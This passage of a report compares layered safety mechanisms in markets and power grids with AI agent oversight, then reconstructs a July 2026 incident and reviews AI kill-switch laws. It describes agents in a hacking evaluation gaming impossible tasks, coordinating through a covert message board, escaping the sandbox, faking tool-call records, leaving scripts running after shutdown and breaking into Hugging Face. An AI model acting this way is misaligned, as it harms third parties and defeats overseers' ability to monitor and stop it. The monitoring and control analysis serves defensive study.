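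One layer can strengthen another's pull. China also had daily limits on how far a single share could rise or fall. According to *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020), a share's upper limit pulled its price more strongly when a market-wide halt was more likely. On one measure, the pull was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the threshold for a halt. The result comes from a small group of shares, so the exact multiple is unreliable.

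An earlier American case is harder to interpret. On 27 October 1997, trading halted for half an hour when the Dow Jones index had fallen 350 points, and the market closed early 24 minutes after the restart, when the day's fall reached 550 points. The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) found that shares in large companies fell by 0.01% a minute in the morning, 0.03% before the first halt and 0.10% before the second. Nearly all the trading firms it interviewed thought the second threshold had drawn prices down towards it. But the fall didn't speed up steadily as prices neared the threshold, and the SEC concluded that one event couldn't settle whether thresholds have this effect. Some firms that traded by computer model said the approaching halts hadn't affected their selling, because their models didn't take halts into account.

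The clearest evidence against the magnet effect comes from March 2020, when the US stock market halted four times in ten days. The WFE, the international trade body for stock exchanges, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before those halts. The WFE is not neutral, because its members operate the halts, but it used detailed trading data.

These findings may be compatible. In 1997 and in China, the second threshold was close to the first and ended the day's trading. In 2020, it was six percentage points beyond the first and would have stopped trading for only 15 minutes, so traders had much less to lose by waiting. Three cases are too few to confirm this explanation, and the Chinese thresholds were also too easily reached. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from a research institute at Finland's central bank, reports that the breaker would have suspended trading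 20 times in the previous summer alone had it been in place.

A known limit could affect an AI agent in a similar way if the agent takes the limit into account and loses something by stopping. Kimi's rush to beat its token budget in Biyani and colleagues' experiment may be an example. An operator could keep the limit secret, but then honest users couldn't plan around it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper on markets, shows that a halt based on volatility instead of a fixed price has a weaker magnet effect. Similarly, an operator could limit how fast a purchasing agent spends, so that rushing would trigger the stop sooner. The agent could still spend a large amount slowly, so the operator would also need to limit total spending.

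### Data centres that left the grid together

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand in Virginia dropped off the grid, although neither the grid's protection nor the data centres' had failed. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, a lightning arrester on a 230-kilovolt line broke and caused a permanent short circuit. The line's relays correctly disconnected it, then tried to reconnect it because most faults on overhead lines are temporary. Each end of the line was set to try three times. Because this fault remained, every attempt caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage nearby.

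| Dip | Seconds after the first | Cause | Length in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Original fault | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both ends reconnect | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | End A reconnects again | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | End B reconnects again | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | End A's last attempt | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | End B's last attempt | 59 |

Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over when the voltage dips. Many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some count the dips and, after a set number within a set time, typically three within one minute, switch to their backup supply until someone reconnects them by hand. In the NERC presentation *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, Bauer (2025) calls this the "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. In one incident, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip and didn't return for hours.

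The rule is reasonable for one data centre, because repeated dips may mean that a longer failure is coming. But many separate owners had similar counters, and the same dips reached them all, causing a common-cause false trip. Grid operators had long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for losing this much demand at once. Frequency rose, voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports voltage. NERC found no serious danger to the grid on that occasion.

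A longer delay might have stopped the two mechanisms from interfering with each other. If every attempt after the first had come 45 seconds later, no minute would have contained more than two dips. The margin would have been less than a second, so a real design would need a longer delay. Customers might then have to wait longer for the line after some temporary faults. Cancelling end B's later attempts would not have been enough, because the third dip came from end A. NERC advises grid companies to consider sensitive loads when they set up automatic reconnection, but to do this they must know how the data centres' equipment will respond.

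The problem has since grown. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and several other states, reported another loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand in February 2025 and one of about 3,800 megawatts on 22 July 2026. In the 2026 event, protection systems disconnected 2,970 megawatts of demand after a line failed. This loss of demand, rather than the line failure itself, raised the voltage and led data centres using another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. The two figures add up to more than the reported total, so some demand may have returned between the disconnections.

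AI services could trigger each other's safeguards in much the same way. Suppose a provider blocks a customer's account after an alarm, and the customer's software sends all its requests to a second provider. If the second provider's monitor misclassifies the sudden traffic as an attack, it will block the customer too, and each provider might consider its own decision sensible.

### Agreeing on order and delays

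Relays in a chain avoid tripping together by waiting for different lengths of time, and exchanges now use delays too. After the halts of March 2020, the main American exchange for index futures agreed to reopen futures five minutes before shares, so that share traders would have a recent price to work from. It also raised the overnight limit on index futures from 5% to 7%, to match the first threshold for a market-wide halt. The MWCB Working Group judged that the halts had worked as intended, though its members were exchanges and trading firms partly judging their own work. The SEC made the rules permanent in its *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022).

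For an AI agent, running checks in an agreed order has little downside as long as every check comes before the action. The harness can hold the command while a path rule, a classifier and perhaps a person examine it in turn, and the files stay unchanged in the meantime. This delays the agent. If the checks take two seconds per command, 500 commands add almost 17 minutes to the task.

Delays carry over less well to layers that act after the fact. A backup relay can wait because engineers know how long the equipment will withstand the current. Nobody has a similar figure for an AI agent, which may do no harm for an hour and then delete a database in nine seconds. The operator could let the backup act immediately on a few irreversible actions and make it wait on everything else. Both layers would sometimes trip on the same action, so the backup should do something mild, such as pausing the agent.

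Someone must also have the authority to set the order in which the layers act. In July 2024, data centres were not subject to NERC's standards, so their owners had no duty to coordinate their counters with the grid's relays. Control of an AI agent's protections may similarly be divided among a model provider, a harness developer and a customer, none of whom can change the others' settings.

### Sending signals between layers

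A protection layer can signal its actions to the other layers. The faulty line in Virginia locked out after the last reconnection attempt, meaning that the relays stopped trying to reconnect it. An AI operator can block automatic restarts in a similar way. When a monitor stops an agent, it writes the agent's identity and the reason to a stop record, and the job manager checks this record before it restarts anything. Only a named person can clear the entry. This takes little software and would solve the restart problem in the earlier illustration.

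But the stop record creates a new weakness, because several layers now depend on it. If it is unavailable, the job manager must either restart agents without checking or refuse to restart any. Refusing is safer when agents can do serious harm, but a fault in one small service would then keep every crashed agent offline. The agents also must not be able to edit the record.

Signals should pass between machines without waiting for a person. In March 2020, the futures exchange learned of each halt in stock trading on a conference call and stopped its own trading by hand about a minute later. According to the MWCB Working Group, about 4,400 contracts traded during those delays. A minute's delay was tolerable there, but an AI agent can run many commands in that time.

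After the events of August 2015, *US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015) proposed using a large number of single-stock halts as another trigger for a market-wide halt. This trigger would work even if the index was based on old prices. Novick and colleagues wrote the paper for BlackRock, a large provider of the affected funds. An AI provider could similarly pause a new model for review if the harness refused commands from an unusual number of agents within a few minutes. But a faulty update to the refusal rule could then stop the whole service, so the provider should check that the refusals have different causes before pausing the model.

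### Giving layers separate sensors

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group recommended that a separate organisation also calculate the S&P 500, so that one failed calculation could not disable the market-wide halt. But the second calculation would not have corrected the index in August 2015 if it had used the same old prices.

Adding a second AI monitor that reads the same transcript of the agent's work protects against some weaknesses in the first monitor, but not against gaps in the transcript. A better second channel might watch the operating system's list of running programs or the network traffic leaving the machine. This would have a good chance of detecting a background script that is missing from the transcript. Both channels could still fail for the same reason, such as someone with permission to switch both off doing so.

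Adding a second monitor is probably the most expensive remedy, because the operator must pay to run it and to investigate its alarms. If either monitor can stop the agent alone, false stops almost double. Using another company's model may also mean sending that company private transcripts. A simple program that checks for unexpected deletions costs much less to run than a second large model, and it may add more protection because it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the first.

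### Testing the layers together

Testing each layer separately can't show how the layers will affect each other. American exchanges test their market-wide halts together several times a year, and the MWCB Working Group recommended that important trading firms take part at least once a year. In 2019, preparations for a joint test of the rule that closes the market for the day revealed two problems. The exchanges had different plans for reopening the next morning, and the system for publishing prices would have rejected some of the closing prices during a halt because it treated them as trades. Both problems arose between mechanisms that presumably worked well enough alone, and the exchanges fixed them.

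This remedy also works for AI with few changes. An operator can copy its agents, monitors, restart services and alarm queue into an isolated environment, then tell an agent to attempt a forbidden deletion. The operator can then check whether the right layer acts first, whether the agent stays stopped, and whether the alarm reaches someone when the queue holds its usual number of flags. The operator should repeat the test with the first layer switched off, because otherwise the backup may never have to act.

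The test mainly requires staff time and an environment realistic enough to include details such as automatic restart. A test on the live service would be more convincing but could disrupt it for customers. The operator also has to repeat the test whenever the model, the harness or the monitors change, which may be every few weeks. Exchanges can run the same test for years because their halt rules rarely change.

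## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: who saw it and who could stop it

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past layers of protection at two companies. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Some of the exercises were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these exercises looked for ways to cheat, which led them to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

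OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. But every run could install software from the same internal server, called a package store, and the agents used it to post messages for each other.

### Ten weeks from the first message to the stop

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first message on the package store | Other agents, from the next day | More messages |
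| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | An OpenAI team, at about this time | No known stop |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's internal network | A security tool, then on-call staff | Staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Monitoring systems, then responders | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as is known | The tests continued |
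| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A security tool, then responders | OpenAI began stopping the tests |

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

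The part of this timeline before 7 July comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR. The three researchers read about 1,300 transcripts, virtually all from 7 July or later. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies from the review.

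The dates of the attack are better supported. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. This period starts earlier than the table's because it includes preparations on outside machines. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read also show agents losing access on 13 July.

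### What each layer covered

| Layer | What it covered | Did it trigger? | Could it stop the agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Each run's direct network connections | Yes | Only on the direct route |
| OpenAI's security alerts | Unusual activity on internal networks and accounts | On 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | No, they only called staff |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions | Mainly coding by OpenAI's own staff | No, it wasn't running on these tests | No |
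| OpenAI's responders | Whatever the alerts brought to them | They acted on 5 and 19 July but not on 27 June | Yes |
| Hugging Face's defences | Hugging Face's own systems | Yes, but staff didn't connect the alerts at first | Only on its own systems |

On 9 July, the sandbox blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got out through the package store. Each run had its own protection, but the store that connected them all was not adequately protected.

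The monitoring of agents examined none of this activity, so nobody can say how well it would have performed. OpenAI has since run a check from its coding product on some of the transcripts and found that the check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The company calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't give the number of transcripts or the rate of false alarms.

Several of Hugging Face's security systems raised alerts during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a secondary account of the company's own report. Staff did not raise the severity of these alerts as they should have, so nobody saw that they were related. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face credits an AI-assisted system with eventually connecting them.

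Much of the attack took place over a weekend, which may have slowed the response. OpenAI's three alerts also came on a Saturday or a Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face's staff then tried to analyse the attack with other companies' commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. These false positives hindered Hugging Face during an emergency, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines.

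Hugging Face's stop could not end the runs at OpenAI, and agents there were still causing damage six days later.

### Failing to see and failing to act

OpenAI seems not to have noticed what agents were doing from 8 to 19 July. Its report mentions no alert in that period, although the agents had reached the internet, started a new message board and attacked another company. Better monitoring might have caught this activity.

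On 27 June, on-call staff failed to act on what they found. They traced the network scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route through the network, but they advised that the test could continue. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but people running a hacking test expect suspicious activity, so what the agents were doing may have looked like part of the exercise. Another sensor would not have helped much, since the staff already had the important facts two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

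The May sighting is harder to classify because OpenAI reports that an internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access, but does not say whether the team told anyone who could stop the runs.

On 5 July, responders acted on incomplete information. The leaders of incident detection and response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, even though on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. Responders dealt with a break-in at one server. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and brought up a clean replacement.

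The rebuild erased the old messages, but agents started a new board within three days. OpenAI notes that these agents came from a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier board, so they may have learned the habit there. If so, cleaning the server could not have removed it. Some agents also came up with the idea independently, including the one that started the most popular board, which had no information that another already existed.

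Hugging Face's failure falls between the two kinds. Its systems had recorded the traffic, but the agents had encoded much of it, so the company could not read it all until it had worked out the encoding. A simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

### Why stopping single runs was not enough

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs. Sandboxing each run individually relies on the runs being separate, but about 1,200 agents joined the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

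A group this large is not necessarily harder to detect. Suppose a monitor examined each run alone and flagged only one in 200 of the runs that had joined the board. If its misses were independent, the chance of at least one flag among 1,200 runs would be

$$1-0.995^{1200} \approx 0.998.$$

The misses would not be independent, so the true figure could be much lower. Still, many agents wrote openly about what they had found. One called the store a "covert mailbox among agents", and a monitor that read its reasoning would have had a good chance of noticing.

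Stopping the group is harder, because ending the flagged run does little harm to the others, which keep everything it has shared. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. Others volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, because the results would help the group. Some left scripts that reported to the board after the agents themselves had submitted their answers and shut down.

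At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all eleven had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was, and there is no sign that anyone ended them as a safety measure.

Activity on the board fell sharply, but the attack continued. According to noze's daily counts, about 5,000 of the 17,600 recorded actions took place on 12 and 13 July, most of them presumably after the mass exit. The remaining agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code early on the 13th. A week later, in a separate test, agents from a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access.

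A better boundary would have enclosed what the runs shared, here the package store and its credentials, just as a busbar has its own zone. A monitor on the store might not have needed to understand the messages. By 20 July, two weeks after the rebuild, the part of the store that held the main board contained about 20 million files and folders. In the sample that Wijk and colleagues inspected, which excluded the messages themselves, fewer than 5% of entries looked like ordinary use. A limit on how many entries agents could create would have been a simple measured trigger.

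That monitor would have missed some of the traffic, because agents also exchanged files through outside services. Stopping the whole group would also have interrupted runs that were not on the board. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 runs, these would have made up 94% of the total. The interruption is a minor drawback for an internal test that staff can repeat later.

Responders began halting ExploitGym on 19 July. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. It then found another version of the model still in use and shut that down on 29 July.

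### Pausing unless the alarm is false

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and evaluations. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged must pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This reverses the default when staff are unsure. Suppose the monitors raise 100 severe alerts, of which ten are genuine. After half an hour, staff have confirmed four genuine alerts and cleared 60 false ones, leaving six genuine and 30 false alerts unresolved. Letting those runs continue would miss six dangerous ones, while pausing them all would interrupt 30 harmless ones. The new default is therefore worthwhile if missing a dangerous run does more than five times as much harm as interrupting a harmless one. That is likely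 for research runs, which can usually resume, but the same rule could be very disruptive for a service that hospitals use.

The rule doesn't help when staff confidently reach the wrong conclusion. The alarm on 27 June was correct, because agents had scanned the network. Under a literal reading of the rule, staff would have had to pause the test, but they could also have called the alarm a false positive on the grounds that a hacking test was bound to set it off. OpenAI is still defining which behaviour requires which response, and this case would be a good test of those definitions. Frequent unnecessary pauses could also lead staff to clear alarms too readily.

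On 19 July, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, from 14:43, agents stole credentials and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's systems. The new limits allow half an hour each for notification and review, so if they had applied to that alert, a pause would have come by 13:03.

Some harms can still happen within thirty minutes. On 11 July, agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38, and 26 minutes later working credentials were on the message board for every other agent to use. The attackers averaged about 160 recorded actions per half hour that day, though Fortune (2026) reports that most actions in the attack failed. To prevent the theft, staff would have needed an alarm about something the agents did before they extracted the data.

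OpenAI says its current monitor would have given more than a day's warning. That is plausible, because agents started the first of the new message boards about 60 hours before they extracted any data, so a monitor could have taken a day and a half to notice and still given a day's warning. But OpenAI has not published how it tested the monitor or how often the monitor raises false alarms. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent researchers to check whether a developer's planned fixes would address the root causes of an incident.

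Even if the claim is right, paging someone earlier would not have been enough by itself. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack, and staff let the test continue. A day's warning would have helped only if the new default, or better judgement, had led someone to pause the runs.

OpenAI is also working on ending evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. This would help on a night or weekend when nobody answers, but not in a case like 27 June, when staff answered and decided against a stop. A fully autonomous shutdown would act on a severe alarm without waiting for anyone. It could have acted before the 26 minutes were up on 11 July if the monitor had detected the theft in time. But every false alarm of that severity would also end a run, so the monitor would need a very low false-alarm rate or a narrow list of triggers, such as an agent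 reaching the internet from a test that should have no connection.

### Controls that don't fail together

OpenAI's main security lesson from the incident is that it needs several independent controls to prevent an attack, several to detect it and several to limit the damage. OpenAI also assumes that models may attack the controls. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alarm that day. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the credentials. If they had managed to switch off the sensors a week earlier, the company might have learned of its part in the attack from Hugging Face.

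To prevent similar intrusions, OpenAI now restricts network access separately at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster, so a weakness in one should not open the other. It has also blocked the research environment's access to the package store and removed the store from that environment.

Agents can fake entries in the transcripts a monitor reads, a weakness that sensors on the machine may not share. Wijk and colleagues found 96 transcripts in which agents had faked tool calls, so that the record showed one command while the machine ran another. All the fakes they found were small experiments. OpenAI, by contrast, says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different runs or different records. The agents left their reasoning unaltered, and the steps they took to set up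 the fakes were visible, so a monitor that read both would probably have noticed the fakes, though one that read only the later commands might have missed them.

The reasoning monitor and the security tool may still alert the same people, who could dismiss both alarms if they regard strange behaviour as normal for a hacking test. OpenAI plans to set out more clearly who may pause an activity and who must approve its restart, but it has not said whether those people will be independent of the teams that run the tests.

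## How laws define what may be stopped, when and by whom

A company that runs a dangerous test normally decides for itself whether to stop it. A law can give that power to someone else, or require the company to have a working way to stop. Perez argues that any such law has to answer four questions:

- What can someone stop, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects?
- Who may stop it, and over whose objection?
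- What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

Anyone can see the danger on an escalator, and anyone may press the stop button. Shutting down a refinery is harder because the person who notices a danger is often not authorized to act on it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

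When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, Anthropic clearly could cut off access, but the two sides disagreed about who should decide, what evidence was enough and whose assessment of the models should prevail.

### Which companies and systems the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) is a bill in the U.S. Congress that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security stop an AI system in operation. Perez describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority this power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Otherwise, its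 sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the law's passage and every year after that.

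These limits are easy to check, but they leave gaps. If an hour on one chip costs $2, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 15 weeks on 20,000 chips. If the price halves, a developer can use twice as much computing and stay below the limit. The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a start-up with a very capable first model would initially be exempt, however fast its sales grew.

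The text is also unclear about whether the $500 million must come from one model or from all of a company's large models. If it must come from one model, the law would not have covered Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, because Anthropic released it that month and it had earned nothing in 2025. The annual update could close such gaps only after someone noticed them.

### The four capabilities and the emergency order

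Under the bill, a covered company would have to be able to do four things:

1. stop inference, which means running the model to produce output;
2. end users' access to the system;
3. suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
4. shut the system down.

These measures mostly act on customer accounts and the model's deployment. None expressly covers an agent's credentials at other companies, the cloud servers that run its harness, the chips or the power supply. The bill also doesn't define "shut down", so a company might claim to have complied once its model stopped answering, even if scripts an agent had left on other machines were still running.

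The third capability, suspending a pattern of use, allows the most selective stop but is also the hardest to prepare. It requires software that recognises the pattern, such as the classifier that Anthropic trained during the June suspension. No company can build a classifier in advance for every pattern, so a useful rule would also have to set a time limit for building a new one.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to take action proportionate to the incident, which might include any of the four measures. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then check that the company had complied,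 through an audit, inspection or similar review.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the department finished reconsidering it. The company would also have 60 days from the order's issue to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, no expiry date for the order and no conditions for restarting the system.

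Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could not pay that fine for long. One with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and might be able to pay the fine while it kept a disputed model running. The Attorney General could also ask a court to make the company comply.

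### Whether the triggers would work

| Covered incident | How someone could establish it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down | Compare the instruction with what the system did | One attempt to stop the system has already met interference |
| Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Count the deaths and losses, and trace the cause | The harm has already happened |
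| Concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism | Discover what the system hid | Nobody can report concealment that nobody has detected |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | Infer the goal from the system's record | Reviewers may disagree about the goal |

Concealment is the reporting trigger most likely to fail. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so if an agent deceived its only monitor, the 15 days might never start. The trigger therefore depends on a second source of evidence, such as network records or a complaint from another company.

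The concealment trigger is also very broad, because it has no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that hid an error message from a log might meet it. SB 53, California's 2025 law on reporting AI incidents, has a narrower definition. Perez notes that the law covers deception that subverts a developer's controls or monitoring only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Similar wording in the federal bill would prevent many false triggers, but someone would then have to judge the risk.

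Ordinary software can use access records to detect some of the bill's examples of loss of control, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access to its own weights or changing a safety setting. An agent's goals are harder to establish. Perez quotes Wijk and colleagues, who found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. That investigation took six days, which would have been far too slow in an emergency. The finding also doesn't establish whether the goal was unintended, because the agents may have been pursuing the high score that OpenAI had set them to achieve, by means that OpenAI had not intended.

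Another problem is that the bill might not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. It counts incidents only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the intrusion began in such a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents had reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, included everything the agents did during the test.

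The bill might cover an unreleased model if its developer already sold other large models. The condition that a company offer systems to others is part of the definition of a covered company, not of a covered system. Broadband Breakfast instead reads the bill as covering only the systems offered, and also points out that the intrusion involved an unreleased model.

SB 53's exclusion is again narrower. It exempts deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so an agent that deceived its developer during a hacking test would not automatically be exempt. But the federal bill's exclusion could end as soon as a test affected an outside computer.

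*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as an answer to both the intrusion and the June suspension. But a known way around a model's safeguards is not one of the four incidents, and the emergency power applies only after an incident has occurred. On the published facts, the Secretary probably could not have used that power in June. So the bill might not cover either of the cases its sponsors cite.

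### Other ways to write a stop into law

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. Once the rules for these systems apply, providers must let a human overseer interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state". The halt must be safe because stopping a system abruptly can do harm, but the Act doesn't define a safe state. It also doesn't specify who may order a halt or on what evidence, and no public authority can order the overseer to use the button.

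Other parts of the Act partly fill this gap. A company that uses a high-risk system must suspend that use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, though Perez points out that the Act gives the company no independent means of discovering the risk. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but this power concerns the model's availability on the market, not the stop button on a running system. A provider that refuses may be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

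SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a model, the model itself and all derivatives under the developer's control. A version that the developer had trained further on medical questions, for example, could be a derivative. If the definition had left out derivatives, a developer could have shut down the original model and kept a slightly altered version running.

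Suppose a developer hosts one model and three derivatives, and users have downloaded 1,000 copies of the weights. A full shutdown would stop the four hosted models but not the 1,000 copies, which the developer can't reach. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't mention derivatives. If a derivative cost $1 million to train, the bill would cover it only if the $100 million test included the cost of the original model.

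SB 1047 would also have required developers to state in advance when they would carry out a full shutdown, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Some operators of computing clusters would have needed their own way to carry out a shutdown.

The PAUSE Act, another failed California bill, had a more specific trigger. If a user of a companion chatbot expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. Software could easily have counted the crises, but deciding whether each one was credible would have taken judgement.

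In November 2026, California's government published recommendations in a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, the recommendations would let state officials halt a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order when the danger passed, and investigate afterwards.

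The developer would have to act first. Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, reports that the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not contain a grave danger. Developers would have to prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, and independent testers would regularly check that models could not resist shutdown or copy themselves to other servers. According to the recommendations, however, models already running on independent outside servers would be difficult to disable.

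| Law or proposal | Status | Who decides on the stop | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee on 26 November 2026 | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident that has occurred |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Adopted in 2024 | A human overseer | Not specified |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The developer | Conditions the developer states in advance |
| California's 2026 proposals | Recommendations | The developer first, then state officials | An imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control |

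California's trigger could allow AI to be stopped before anyone was hurt, while the federal bill's threshold of ten deaths could not. But officials applying California's trigger would have to predict the harm, and they could be wrong.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the recommendations would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. OpenAI's on-call staff learned of the agents' network scan on 27 June. If the scan had been a reportable incident, the 48-hour deadline would have fallen on 29 June, almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the 15-day deadline on 12 July, during the attack. Staff would still have had to recognise the scan as serious to report it sooner.

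Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations would also let California limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of these recommendations is binding. State legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

Congress may restrict what California can do. Broadband Breakfast reports that the original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill, would bar states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could block much of California's plan, although the barred areas do not include emergency shutdowns. One of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

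### What the incident record shows

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method and had two language models classify the other 1,400. He then excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, there was no stop. In one of these, a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete. The other 241 incidents had these kinds of stop:

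| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a regulator or other executive body | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical stop | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have used an existing stop mechanism. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 were coded as lacking the legal authority for it and 126 as lacking the technology.

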